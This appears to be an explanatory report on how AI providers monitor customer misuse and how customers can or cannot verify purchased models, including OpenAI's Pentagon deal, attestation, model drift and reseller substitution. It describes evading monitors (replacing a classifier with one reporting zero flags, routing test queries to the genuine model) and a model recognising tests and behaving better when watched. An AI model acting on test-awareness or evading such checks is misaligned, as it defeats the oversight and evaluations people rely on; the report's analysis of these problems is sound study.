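A provider can supply a classifier that runs on the customer's own machines, scores each conversation for signs of misuse and flags the suspicious ones. The text stays on those machines, and the provider receives only the flags or a count of them. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* suggests a similar arrangement for cloud companies, with an automated system that keeps and inspects records only when a highly precise test indicates a particular kind of misuse.

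That precision is hard to achieve when misuse is rare. Suppose that 1 conversation in 100,000 is misuse, and that a classifier catches 90% of misuse and wrongly flags 0.1% of everything else. Ten million conversations would include 100 cases of misuse, of which the classifier would flag 90. It would also flag about 10,000 of the innocent conversations, or roughly 100 false flags for each true one. In general, if r is the share of conversations that are misuse, s the share of misuse that the classifier catches and f the share of innocent conversations that it flags, then the share of flags that are correct is

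rs / (rs + f(1−r)).

Here that comes to 0.9%, so a provider that suspended a customer over one flag would nearly always be wrong. Someone must therefore be allowed to read the flagged content. Reading it all would take about 840 hours, at five minutes per flag.

A second classifier could sort the flags first, but it helps only to the extent that its mistakes differ from those of the first. Classifiers' errors tend to have a pattern. Tamkin and colleagues found that Anthropic's classifiers wrongly flagged the combat statistics of monsters in Dungeons & Dragons and requests for advice on résumés, perhaps because résumés are full of personal details. The classifiers also missed conversations, flagging only 31% of those in a group devoted to unconstrained role-play on sensitive themes.

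Misuse is easier to detect when it is concentrated in one customer's requests. If the agency sends 40,000 requests a day and none is misuse, the classifier would produce about 40 flags a day. If 1% of the requests were misuse, it would produce about 400, and the provider could notice that jump from the count alone. But a security agency's ordinary reports are full of suspects and surveillance, so its false-flag rate might be well above 0.1% even without misuse. The provider would need someone to read a sample before it knew what count was normal.

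### Proving which software ran

The agency's technicians control its servers, so they could replace the classifier with a program that always reports zero flags. Attestation is meant to prevent this. It is a signed statement from a processor about which software it is running, and it could work like this for Heron:

1. The provider and the agency agree on a program that contains the classifier and passes requests to Heron. The provider computes the program's hash, a short code that changes if anybody alters the program.
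2. The agency loads the program into a protected area of a processor, which its own administrators cannot read or modify.
3. The processor computes the hash of whatever the agency has loaded.
4. The provider sends a random number, so that the agency cannot reuse an old statement.
5. The processor signs the hash and the random number with a secret key tied to the hardware.
6. The provider uses the manufacturer's public records to check the signature, and compares the hash with its own. A match means that the agreed program was running.

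On an air-gapped network, somebody would have to carry the random number in and the signed statement out.

*Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (2026) extends the method to individual answers by adding a hash of the user's request and the model's response to the signed document. The user can then check that a given response went through a known safety filter, while the developer keeps the rest of the system private. At the agency, an inspector could check the same way whether a stored summary had passed through the classifier.

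Attestation doesn't show whether the agency's purpose was permitted. If an archivist and an officer choosing surveillance targets send Heron the same reports with the same instruction to shorten them, the processor signs the same program and request hashes for both. They use the summary differently, but that happens outside the processor. Attestation also doesn't reveal a second copy of Heron running on an ordinary server. The provider can reduce that risk by encrypting the model and releasing the key only to machines that pass attestation.

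Customers may also want proof of what the provider receives. Shiina, Takahashi and colleagues (2026), in *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI*, built a system that keeps a user's data inside a protected machine unless the system first records exactly what is leaving, who will get it and the stated reason. The user can read this log, and any tampering with it would show. Recording each disclosure added about 0.5% to the time AI agents took on benchmark tasks. If Heron's provider received flagged passages this way, the agency could confirm that it had sent 40 passages, not 4,000. The log would also show the reason given for each passage, but that might not be the real reason.

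### People who are allowed to look

A provider's employees can learn what a customer uses the product for if they work alongside the customer. An engineer with a security clearance who sits with the agency's analysts would soon hear what the summaries were for. But secrecy rules might stop the engineer from telling the executives who could suspend the agency's access, as they would have stopped Google's cleared team in Israel. An engineer whose job is to make the product useful to the agency may also be slow to report the agency.

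Employees and outsiders can use a reporting channel to tell a provider what its product is being used for. A newspaper's tip gave Microsoft the details it needed to find the relevant invoices in its second review. The channel is much less useful for classified work, because an analyst who told the provider about a secret surveillance programme could be prosecuted. It would be safer for the analyst to go to an official inspector or a legislative committee. That might stop the misuse, but the provider would not necessarily hear about it.

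### OpenAI's agreement with the Pentagon

OpenAI says it has combined several of these methods. In late February 2026 it agreed to supply models for classified work to the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) sets out three "red lines" that bar the department from using OpenAI's technology for mass domestic surveillance, to direct autonomous weapons, or for high-stakes automated decisions such as social credit scores. The department's talks with Anthropic over similar limits had collapsed just before the agreement.

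In the statement, OpenAI argues that technical controls make these limits more enforceable than a usage policy alone. The Pentagon gets the models only through the cloud, with safeguards that OpenAI runs around them and calls its safety stack. OpenAI retains "full discretion" over this stack and says the arrangement lets it "independently verify" that nobody crosses the red lines, partly by running and updating classifiers. It also says the models will not run on devices in the field, where they might control a weapon. OpenAI engineers with security clearances help the government use the system, and cleared safety researchers are "in the loop".

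That phrase could mean that the researchers read every flagged request, or that they attend a monthly meeting. OpenAI does not explain what the system logs, how long it keeps the logs, who reads the flags, or whether a researcher with a clearance who found a breach could describe it to an executive without one. OpenAI says it could terminate the contract if the Pentagon broke the terms, though it does not expect that to happen.

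A classifier also needs a definition of what to detect, and the contract's definition was disputed from the start. The first published text allowed the Pentagon to use the system for "all lawful purposes" and barred "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information. According to Transformer's *OpenAI's Pentagon red lines are a mirage*, the Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency told Congress in 2021 that it buys phone location data in bulk and does not believe it needs a warrant. Katrina Mulligan, OpenAI's head of national security partnerships, conceded that the company could not protect against an agency buying commercial data, but said the contract prohibited mass domestic surveillance.

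After protests by users and employees, OpenAI announced new wording on 2 March, under which the system "shall not be intentionally used for domestic surveillance of U.S. persons". The ban covers deliberate tracking with purchased data. OpenAI also said the Pentagon had affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would not use the service without a new agreement.

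Laperruque (2026), in *Five Unresolved Issues in OpenAI's Deal With the Department of Defense*, objected that the government often treats its collection of Americans' data as incidental, and so unintentional. US Special Operations Command bought location data from a Muslim prayer app with 98 million users. If only 1% were American, that would be nearly a million people. Laperruque added that the government has long counted collecting data as surveillance, but not searching data it already holds. So if an officer asked the model to trace one American through purchased records, OpenAI might count the resulting flag as a breach while the Pentagon called it a false alarm.

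Excluding the intelligence agencies would remove some of the riskiest users, but Laperruque asked what would stop an excluded agency from having another military office run a task for it. Even a complete log might show only that office's account. Brad Carson, a former under secretary of the Army, told The Intercept (2026) that he did not believe the exclusion was in the contract. Carson co-founded a political group that Anthropic partly funds, so he was not neutral.

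Tillipman considers the safety stack perhaps the most meaningful protection in the deal, because it could prevent a forbidden use as it happens, while termination would come too late. The public does not know which term prevails if the safety stack blocks something that the "all lawful purposes" clause allows. In a January 2026 strategy memo, the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, had told the department to use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". Transformer doubted that the safety stack would hold, citing British government researchers who had found ways around every AI system's safeguards.

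### What the released contracts added

The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (September 2026) describes more than 400 pages of documents the outlet obtained through a lawsuit. A 27 February amendment to OpenAI's contract confirms that the company will embed engineers with the military, including in combatant commands. The amendment also has a section headed "System Oversight", which the government blacked out completely. The documents released on Google's and xAI's equivalent agreements contain no such section, but the comparison is incomplete because the government had not yet released those companies' contracts for classified networks.

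In another document, the Pentagon asked OpenAI for a model with "minimal refusal rates". *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026) reports that OpenAI called the document a draft and said it had rejected the wording. A government lawyer first confirmed that the document was the signed contract, then told The Intercept hours later to disregard the confirmation. The Intercept had requested only final contracts, and nothing in the released papers was marked as a draft. If OpenAI's account is right, it resisted pressure to weaken its safeguards. The lawyer's reversal also shows that even the government's lawyer was briefly unsure what the contract said.

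OpenAI's arrangement gives it a better chance of seeing misuse than Heron's provider has with an air-gapped copy. Outsiders cannot judge how much better, because the only public evidence for the monitoring is OpenAI's own description and a heading above a redacted page.

### The case against monitoring

Monitoring can harm customers who are doing nothing wrong. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025), which proposes giving cyber defenders early access to powerful AI, recommends monitoring them but acknowledges that this could expose their customer data, finances and intellectual property. It also notes that developers have a commercial incentive to compete by monitoring less, because users may prefer a developer that protects their privacy. A provider that insisted on reading flagged text could lose the customers who are most careful with their data to a rival that didn't.

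An intelligence agency's flagged passages are likely to include some of its most sensitive material, since a classifier designed to detect surveillance would pick that out. They would also contain the names of people under investigation, who never agreed to let a software company read about them.

The other objection is that if a company can watch how an army uses a model and switch it off, its executives have some influence over military decisions that voters never gave them. Tillipman argues that the Pentagon accepted OpenAI's terms because they removed the risk that a supplier would disable the system in the middle of an operation. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, seemed to accept a limited role, telling employees, "You do not get to make operational decisions." He also expected a competitor to offer the Pentagon whatever it wanted.

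The objection is strongest against safeguards that block requests automatically. A false alarm could deny an officer a lawful answer in an emergency, and with a classifier like the one above, most alarms would be false. A system that only flags requests leaves the decision with the officer and lets someone review it afterwards, but it also lets forbidden uses go ahead. A provider could reserve blocking for the few uses where mistakes are rare or the harm would be irreversible. It could also still decline to renew the contract, as any supplier can.

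### Could an independent body receive the flags?

One answer to both objections is to have an independent body read the flags instead of the provider's staff or the agency's managers. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former OpenAI engineer, told The Intercept that independent assessment of AI companies' risks would serve the public better than the companies' own reports. The body reading the flags would be independent of the customer as well as the provider. Its staff would hold clearances, read the flagged passages at the agency, and tell the provider only whether each use was permitted, forbidden or unclear.

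One reader could handle the flags from a single agency. If the agency sent 40,000 requests a day and 1 in 100,000 was misuse, the reader would check about 40 flags a day, which would take a little over three hours, and would find a true case roughly every three days. A service handling ten million requests a day would need more than a hundred full-time readers. At that scale, the body would have to sample the flags or use a stricter classifier, and either would miss more misuse.

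This would keep the agency's secrets from the provider. The people named in the files would gain nothing, since another official would be reading about them. It would also only partly settle the question of power. If the body judged each use by the provider's usage policy, the provider would still be writing the rules. If it judged by the law alone, nobody would enforce the provider's extra restrictions, and the government often keeps its interpretation of national-security surveillance law secret.

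To judge a purpose, the readers would need not only the flagged text but also the ability to question the analyst and see what the agency did next. They would also need to tell the provider about the classifier's mistakes, perhaps in general terms, so that the provider could correct it. Even the word "forbidden" might be classified if it revealed that a secret programme existed.

The Pentagon planned a working group of AI companies, cloud providers and its own officials, but OpenAI described it as a forum for dialogue about capabilities, privacy and security, which is very different from reviewing flags. The effectiveness of a body that did review them would depend on who appointed it, who could dismiss its staff and what its findings led to. The contract could require the provider to suspend a use that the body found forbidden, or the law could let the body stop the use itself. Without either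 arrangement, the body could find a breach but be unable to stop it.

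## Why can a customer not tell how a purchased model will behave?

Unlike the provider, the security agency can read every summary Heron produces, but it still has trouble predicting the next one. The agency did not train the model and has seen few of the provider's tests, and other companies made some of the decisions that shaped the product.

### Inputs and outputs only

Most customers have black-box access to a model: they can send it inputs and read its outputs, but they can't see its weights, training data or internal workings. The agency's air-gapped copy includes the weights, but nobody there could work out from billions of numbers whether Heron will drop the word "unconfirmed" from a given report. In practice, the agency learns about Heron by trying it, as other customers do.

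Trying a model shows what it does with particular inputs. A customer who wants to know why it did so needs an explanation, which may have to pass through several companies in a supply chain. *AI Supply Chains* (Hopkins, Cen and colleagues, 2025) analyses what happens to the explanation along the way, using the example of a hiring tool that scores job applicants partly on the basis of scores from another company's model. To explain a rejection, the tool's developer makes many small changes to the application and fits a straight-line approximation to how the score changes. Doing the same for the other company's model could take thousands of paid queries, so the developer accepts that company's explanation without checking it and multiplies it by its own. If an extra year of experience adds two points to the other company's score, and each of those points adds three to the final score, the developer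 reports that the extra year adds six points to the final score.

Every such figure is an estimate, and the multiplication carries its error along. If the true upstream effect was 1.5 points rather than two, the developer's answer is wrong by 1.5 points rather than by 0.5. For a chain of d models, Hopkins and colleagues proved that the expected squared error of the final explanation is at most

C^(d−1) × e + K × (1 + C + … + C^(d−2)),

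where e is the error in the explanation of the model furthest upstream, and C and K are constants that depend on how strongly the models respond to their inputs and how noisy the estimates are. If C is 2 and the chain has four models, the limit is 8e + 7K. When C is above 1, the limit grows exponentially with the length of the chain.

They then simulated chains of small neural networks, with 50 runs and 100 artificial cases in each. They compared the explanations assembled along the chain with those computed by querying the whole chain at once. The two agreed less as chains grew longer and as each model drew on more upstream models. A person who followed the assembled explanation would also have had to change more about their application to reverse the decision. The networks and data were artificial, so the simulation supports the mechanism but does not estimate how large the error would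 be in a commercial product.

### Summaries in place of documentation

A customer that cannot look inside a model can ask for documentation, but may not get much detail. *How Supply Chain Dependencies Complicate Bias Measurement and Accountability Attribution* (Sharma and Molamohammadi, 2026) reviewed the research and law on hiring systems that combine several vendors' products. It found that employers often receive a high-level summary instead of detailed documentation, although they are the ones a rejected applicant can sue. New York City's Local Law 144, in force since July 2023, requires an annual bias audit of automated hiring tools and places every duty on the employer. A vendor can decline to take part in the audit by citing trade secrets. According to research the review cites, only 5% of employers posted the required reports.

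A customer with full documentation of each component would still lack information about the combined system, because bias can build up across components. US employment regulators use a four-fifths rule, which treats a selection rate for one group below 80% of the highest group's rate as a sign of discrimination. Suppose a program for reading résumés passes on 90% of applications from group A and 80% from group B, a ratio of 0.89. A ranking model from another vendor then selects 50% of the A applications it receives and 44% of the B applications, a ratio of 0.88. Each component satisfies the rule, but together they select 45% of group A and 35.2% of group B, a ratio of 0.78, which is below the 80% threshold.

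Sharma and Molamohammadi add that the law is unclear about which component an auditor should treat as "the tool" and whether to measure at screening, interview or final offer. In the example above, the choice of component determines whether the employer passes. Their paper has no measurements of its own, so it doesn't show how often real hiring systems fail in this way.

### Benchmark scores and the customer's own work

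The scorecard that Heron's integrator received consists mostly of benchmark results. A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions with known answers, which makes models easy to compare but is a poor guide to how they handle work that doesn't resemble the questions. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, tested OpenAI's GPT-4o mini and Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on two benchmarks. GPT-4o mini scored 45% on graduate-level science questions and Qwen scored 43%, so a buyer who saw only those figures might have thought the models interchangeable. But on competition mathematics, GPT-4o mini scored 14% and Qwen 3%. The agency could not tell from either benchmark how well either model summarises an intelligence report.

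In a well-documented case from 2021, a buyer's figures contradicted a vendor's. Epic Systems, which makes software for medical records, had supplied hundreds of American hospitals with a statistical model, not a language model, that estimates a patient's risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong and colleagues, 2021) checked the model against 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan.

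The researchers measured how often the model gave a higher score to a randomly chosen patient with sepsis than to one without. Random guessing would score 0.5 on this measure, and a perfect model would score 1. Epic's documentation gave figures between 0.76 and 0.83, but the result at Michigan was 0.63. At the alert threshold the researchers used, the model missed 67% of the 2,552 patients who developed sepsis. It raised an alert for 18% of all hospital stays, and about one alert in eight was correct.

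Epic objected that the study left out the tuning hospitals are supposed to do before using the model. A different threshold would have changed the number of alerts but not the 0.63, which does not depend on any threshold. Hospitals have different patients and different ways of deciding when sepsis began, so a model can do well on one hospital's records and badly on another's. The gap between the figures therefore does not mean that Epic made its numbers up.

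Michigan could run this check because its records showed which patients later developed sepsis. The agency can also check for some faults, since an analyst with the original report can see whether Heron dropped "unconfirmed". But if a summary makes someone look like a threat, the agency may never find out whether that person was one, so it has no outcome to check the summary against.

### Instructions the customer did not write

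The agency's analysts cannot see the system prompt, the standing instructions that the integrator gives Heron. System prompts can affect answers in ways that their writers did not intend. *Position is Power* tested this on six commercial models that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google released in 2024. The researchers told each model that it was talking to a member of one of 50 groups, such as Christians, union members or people with a disability. They put this information either in the system prompt or in the user's message. Then they asked for a 200-word description of each group and used software to score how negative each description was, from 0 to 1.

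For each group described, the researchers measured the gap between the most and least negative descriptions given to different audiences. In five of the six models, the average gap was wider when the system prompt named the audience than when the user's message did. The difference was 0.34 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 0.20 for Gemini 1.5 Pro and 0.13 for GPT-4o, while GPT-4o mini showed practically none. For example, Claude described centrists as people who protect an unequal status quo when the system prompt identified the reader as a socialist, but described them neutrally, as pragmatists between left and right, when the user's message gave the same information.

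The researchers also asked the models to rank four cases by priority in 40 scenarios, including organ transplants. Gemini 1.5 Pro swapped its second- and third-ranked transplant patients depending on whether the system prompt or the user mentioned that the user was Black. Providers have since replaced all six models, so the sizes of these effects may be out of date. The concern remains because a customer's bias test covers the product with its current instructions, which somebody else can later change.

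A customer can sometimes detect hidden instructions from the bill. Companies charge by the token, a unit of roughly one short word, and the charge includes tokens in added instructions. In *Forty Questions*, Parikh (2026) sent models the question "What is today's date?" through OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes requests to many model hosts. The bill was for 12 input tokens with GPT-4o and 1,247 with Grok 4.7. Most of the excess was the same across requests, which suggests a fixed block of text, but Parikh could not read it or tell whether the model's developer or OpenRouter had added it. Five other models gave the correct date although the bill included no tokens for supplying it, so a bill shows only the minimum amount of text added. *AgentProv* (2026) compared token counts at 75 hosted open models with the counts that each model's official format should produce, and 44% did not match.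 Some mismatches came from hidden instructions and others from harmless formatting differences.

### One name, several models

A customer could test a product thoroughly, including its instructions, and the behavior they tested could still be gone a month later. Facchini measured such a change in a single model, a dated version of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 that was supposed to stay fixed. In September 2025 and again a year later, the model received the same 5,400 requests to decide how much to invest in a start-up, with only the founder's name and university varying. Founders from elite universities at first received amounts 0.47 standard deviations higher than other founders, but a year later the difference was 0.37. An advantage of 0.30 standard deviations for French names over white American names had disappeared.

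Taken together, the nine effects that Facchini tracked had changed by more than chance would explain (p = 0.005). No single effect passed a stricter test that accounted for the small sample of 36 names and the nine comparisons. The evidence that the overall pattern of bias changed is therefore fairly strong, but the evidence about which part changed is much weaker. When Facchini repeated the test five weeks later, most of the effects had changed much less than over the year.

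Replacing a model can also shift a bias to something an old audit does not measure. In the 2025 test, the DeepSeek model funded elite founders 7 percentage points more often than others and, among those it funded, gave them about €30,000 more. With its successor, the gap in investment size fell to about €9,000, but the gap in funding rates grew to 33 percentage points. A fund that kept checking only the size of its investments would have concluded that the problem was shrinking.

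Providers announce some changes, but sometimes with less notice than they promised. OpenAI's stated policy is to give six months' notice before it withdraws a generally available model, but it gave only three for the version of GPT-4.1 that Facchini tested. Mistral, a French provider, also promised six months and gave three. On 8 October 2026 Google began sending requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash to Gemini 3.8 Flash. It recorded this in a changelog but not in the responses themselves. None of the contracts that Facchini examined guaranteed a stable model.

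Smaller changes may come with no notice. OpenAI's older interface returns each answer with a code that identifies the setup behind it. Ristea and Mavroudis (2026), in *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, sent the same prompt to six OpenAI model names 69,600 times between March and May 2026. The most stable name, a dated version, returned 37 different codes, and the least stable returned 223. A code can change because OpenAI moved the model to other hardware, so a different code does not prove that the model's behaviour changed. But customers cannot use the codes to confirm that they are still using the model they tested, and OpenAI's newer interface leaves the codes out.

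Other studies did find changes in behaviour. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) put the same questions to one fixed version in June and August, and by August the model refused two questions about veterinary cases that it had answered before. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes a test of ChatGPT-5 in which the balance between harmful and helpful behaviour in long conversations reversed within two months, though the model name stayed the same. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) recalls an older example, in which the share of GPT-4's code that ran directly fell from 52% to 10% between March and June 2023, partly because the model had started putting formatting marks around its code. A programmer could easily have deleted the marks, but software that ran the code unedited stopped working.

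Even the agency's air-gapped copy of Heron changes when someone installs an update, and the agency's earlier tests then describe the previous version.

### Does the interface serve the advertised model?

A company that sells access to someone else's model can save money by running a cheaper one without telling customers. How often this happens seems to depend heavily on the kind of seller.

Zhang and colleagues studied unofficial resellers, which offer models such as GPT-5 at a discount or in countries where the developer does not sell them. They found 17 such services used in 187 research papers. They then audited three popular ones by comparing the answers to a set of identifying questions with those of known models. Of 24 combinations of reseller and model, 11 failed the check and another three looked doubtful. On the researchers' own test systems, the check wrongly flagged an honest seller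 3% of the time, so one would expect fewer than one false alarm among the 24. The models that two of the resellers sold as GPT-5 most resembled GLM-4-9B, a small open model.

The largest loss of accuracy was in three resellers' versions that the identity check had recognised as Gemini 2.5 Flash. Google's own Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 84% of a set of medical exam questions correctly, while the resellers' versions each managed about 37%. The check may have missed three substitutions, or the resellers may have run the right model with settings that damaged its answers, but Zhang and colleagues could not establish the cause. A customer who checked only the model's identity would have missed this loss of accuracy.

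Parikh's audit of OpenRouter, whose sellers are easier to identify, was more reassuring. Of 96 hosted copies of 13 open models, 92 matched the model their sellers had advertised. The method identifies a model by its unusual preferences when asked for a one-word answer. Asked to name a smell, for instance, one model may keep answering "petrichor" where most others choose "lavender". With forty such answers, the method picked the right model from 94 candidates 92.5% of the time. Parikh asked each copy 96 questions, four times each, and the audit cost $7.20.

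Of the other four, one behaved like the advertised model with its reasoning switched off, and two remained unexplained. The last was sold as Meta's Llama 4 Maverick but answered like Google's Gemma 4. It usually gave its name as Gemma 4 when asked, and its token counts matched Gemma 4's exactly. The seller insisted that it was running Meta's official release and did not address the token counts. Within a week after Parikh reported it to the seller, OpenRouter no longer listed that copy.

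The two audits covered different markets, so neither gives a rate for AI services in general. Even when hosts are honest, the same model can perform differently from one to another. *You Cannot Pick a Provider From the Price List* (2026) found that accuracy on harder tasks varied by tens of percentage points between companies hosting the same open model, and that higher-priced hosts gave faster answers but not better ones.

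Customers can run checks of this kind themselves. In *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026) designed one that needs 250 requests and costs less than five US cents. They also explain that a seller could beat it by watching for likely test questions and sending only those to the genuine model. The check can raise false alarms, since a changed system prompt may shift the answers as much as a changed model would. *API-TAIL* (2026) points out that if a seller substitutes a cheaper model for only some requests, no single response will reveal it.

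### What 3,000 clean tests establish

Suppose the agency gives up on scorecards and tests Heron itself. Its analysts have the model summarize 3,000 reports, compare each summary with the original, and find that Heron kept the word "unconfirmed" every time. How often might Heron still drop the word in future summaries?

If Heron fails on each report with probability p, and the tests are independent, the chance of no failures in 3,000 tests is (1−p)^3000. That chance is 5% when p is about 0.1% (0.0998%), and lower when p is higher. Statisticians therefore call 0.1% the 95% upper bound on the failure rate. For a run without failures, this bound is approximately 3 divided by the number of tests.

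At a failure rate of 0.1%, 40 of the agency's 40,000 daily requests would fail. The true rate may be far lower, or even zero, but the tests cannot rule out 0.1%. To lower the bound to 0.01%, the agency would need about 30,000 clean tests. At five minutes each, checking them would take an analyst 2,500 hours.

The calculation also assumes that the tests resemble real use. A third of the agency's reports are in a dialect that nobody has tested Heron on. If all 3,000 test reports were in the standard language, the bound applies only to the other two thirds. Heron could drop "unconfirmed" from its summaries of 3% of the dialect reports and still pass every test. The agency would get about 1,000 faulty summaries in 100,000, ten times the number the bound seems to imply.

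The tests may not be independent either. If an analyst made the 3,000 by rewording each of 30 reports a hundred times, and Heron treats all versions of a report alike, the agency has in effect run only 30 tests. The upper bound for 30 clean tests is 9.5%.

The calculation is also invalid if the model can detect that it is being tested. Test reports often have obviously invented names or repeatedly ask for the same thing, and a model may have learned in training to take more care with text that looks like an exam. If Heron recognises 90% of the agency's tests and never fails on those, only the other 300 are evidence of its ordinary behaviour, and the bound rises to about 1%. The agency can't make this correction because it doesn't know what share of the tests Heron recognises. Since only one in ten tests would be informative, it would take 30,000 tests of the same kind in total to bring the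 bound back down to about 0.1%.

### Untold or unknown?

Other parties already have some of the information the agency lacks. The provider has a log of dropped qualifiers, the integrator has its standing instructions, and the company that hosts the model knows which model it loaded and when it last changed the settings. A disclosure duty or a term in the purchase contract could require them to share this information with the agency.

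Nobody knows other facts, such as how Heron handles the dialect. The provider has never seen the agency's reports, which often mention weapons and suspects, so it also doesn't know how its next safety filter will affect them. If Heron behaves differently when it detects a test, the provider's own tests may have misled the provider too. Epic may well have believed its sepsis figures, but it could not have known how the model would do on Michigan's patients until somebody compared the model's scores with Michigan's records.

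Sharma and Molamohammadi argue that no single company in a hiring system could see enough to audit the whole, even if every company cooperated fully. That is true of any company acting alone, but fully cooperating companies could run the assembled product on the customer's own cases and count the bad outcomes, as Michigan did without Epic's help. Working out which component to repair would be harder.

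Customers often find it hard to tell which kind of gap they face. The provider could truthfully say it knows of no problem with the dialect whether it had run 3,000 tests or none. The agency learns more by asking how many tests the provider ran on the dialect, who wrote them, and which version of Heron it tested.

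## What would let a customer judge a model before relying on it?

Asking a supplier how many tests it ran helps only if the supplier has a reason to answer. The law sometimes provides one, but more often the customer has to write a duty to answer into the contract or run its own tests.

Suppose a US federal benefits office wants software that summarises disability claims. A claim file holds about forty pages of forms, doctors' letters and work records, which a caseworker reads before deciding whether to pay. The integrator offers the office a version of its product, built on Heron. The head of claims, who is accountable for wrong decisions, asks how often a summary would leave out a fact that changes the decision.

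Nobody yet knows what would let a customer judge a model before relying on it. In Heron's case, the provider has noticed that the model drops the word "unconfirmed" but has never seen a claim file, and the integrator doesn't know about the omission.

### What European law makes providers tell integrators

A company that builds a model into its own system cannot warn its customers about a fault that the provider never mentioned. Article 53 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task, to give such companies documentation that gives them a good understanding of what the model can and cannot do. Annex XII lists the minimum contents, including the model's intended tasks, usage policy, release date, architecture, training and test data, and how it works with other software.

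The annex does not list test results or known faults. Dropping "unconfirmed" is clearly a limitation, so a provider acting in good faith would disclose it under the general duty. But a provider that disclosed every item in the annex and nothing else could argue that it had complied. Article 53 also preserves the legal protection of trade secrets and confidential business information. That protection makes more sense for a model's architecture, which a rival could copy, than for a list of faults, which a rival could use mainly in its advertising.

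Article 53 of the EU AI Act requires model providers to give documentation to companies that build the model into their own systems. A hospital that buys the finished product has no right to the documentation under that article, unless the hospital builds its own system on the model. The Act also exempts providers of openly licensed models from this duty, except for the most advanced models.

Providers have had the duty since 2 August 2025, but the European Commission could not enforce it until a year later. According to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), the Commission can now demand documents, get access to a model to evaluate it and order corrective measures. It can also fine a provider up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. According to Sorena's *GPAI and foundation model obligations*, providers of models already on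 the market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. In December 2026, an integrator that uses one of those older models may therefore still be waiting for the model's documentation.

An integrator that thinks a provider has broken the rules can complain to the European Commission. *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) promises confidentiality but does not accept anonymous complaints, and it asks for reasons and enough information to assess the case. This can be hard to provide when the integrator's complaint is that it lacks information. The integrator also depends on the provider for its product, and the provider might guess who complained.

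### What American agencies have to ask for

US federal rules put the duty on the buyer. Vought (2025), in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, told agencies what to request whenever they buy a language model. Russell Vought directs the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which sets purchasing policy for the federal government, and officials call this memo M-26-04. Agencies must request four things:

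- the model's acceptable use policy
- a summary document, or "card", about the model, the system or its data
- guides for users
- a way for users to report bad outputs

M-26-04 carries out an executive order against "woke AI" that requires models to be truthful and ideologically neutral. An agency that needs more than the four items may ask about, for example, the system prompt, the safety filters, the vendor's bias tests and any changes a reseller has made, but its requests should concern the order's two principles. Heron's fault arguably falls under truthfulness, because the order requires models to acknowledge uncertainty when reliable information is incomplete.

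Vought conceded that a vendor further from the developer usually has less information to share. When an agency buys through an integrator, what it learns depends on how willing the developer is to cooperate. The memo also advises agencies not to demand sensitive technical data, such as model weights, where practicable. It encourages agencies to apply the memo to national security systems but doesn't require them to, so the security agency in the earlier example could probably ignore it.

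Under OMB's memo M-26-04, agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing policies. The Department of Energy's *Acquisition Letter No. AL-2026-05* (2026), which implements the memo at the department, is dated 8 May. M-26-04 expires on 11 December 2027 unless OMB extends it. It supplements M-25-22, an April 2025 memo on buying AI. Under M-25-22, agencies should consider requiring updated disclosures when a vendor adds new AI features to a product they already use.

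The newest rule is a contract clause from the General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates contracts that other agencies buy through. The clause took effect on 19 October 2026. Will (2026) explained in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* that GSA issued the clause as a "class deviation", which makes it binding policy while the formal rulemaking continues. Officials can also add it to existing contracts. The law firm Wiley Rein (2026) noted in *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* that the clause overrides any conflicting terms in a vendor's terms of service.

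### Complete documents that answer nothing

The benefits office requests the four items and receives them all: a clear usage policy, a user guide, a model card and a general email inbox for complaints, which M-26-04 accepts. The model card reports how well Heron summarises news articles, but the head of claims still doesn't know how often a summary would lose an important fact.

Some providers do not disclose even this much. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored developers out of 100 on how much they disclose about their models. The average was 40, down from 58 the year before, although part of the fall may reflect new questions and newly included companies. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. IBM sells models too, so the gap suggests that much of the secrecy is a choice. But the index measures whether a company publishes information,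 and a high score doesn't mean that the information would help someone deciding disability claims.

The benefits office learns more by asking a narrower question. It requests every recorded case in which Heron dropped or changed a word expressing doubt, and the number of tests the record is based on. It also makes a truthful answer a condition of payment. M-26-04 tells agencies to make compliance with its own requirements a condition of payment, so that they can end a contract if the vendor refuses to correct a violation. The integrator forwards the question, and the provider replies that "unconfirmed" sometimes disappears from summaries of long reports and that it has never measured how often.

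That reply still doesn't give a failure rate for claim files, but it does tell the office what to look for.

### A test on the office's own files

The remaining obstacle is that nobody has run Heron on disability claims. The customer can do so in an acceptance test, which a product must pass before the customer pays for it or uses it. The head of claims sets the pass mark before anyone sees a result, because changing the mark afterwards would be tempting. She decides that losing a decisive fact in 1% of summaries would be unacceptable.

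A customer could test 300 files and allow no failures. A product with a 1% failure rate would pass that test about 5% of the time. But a good product, with a failure rate of 0.2%, would fail it 45% of the time, because one failure is enough to reject it. If she tests 630 files and allows two failures, the 1% product still passes about 5% of the time, but the good product fails only 13% of the time.

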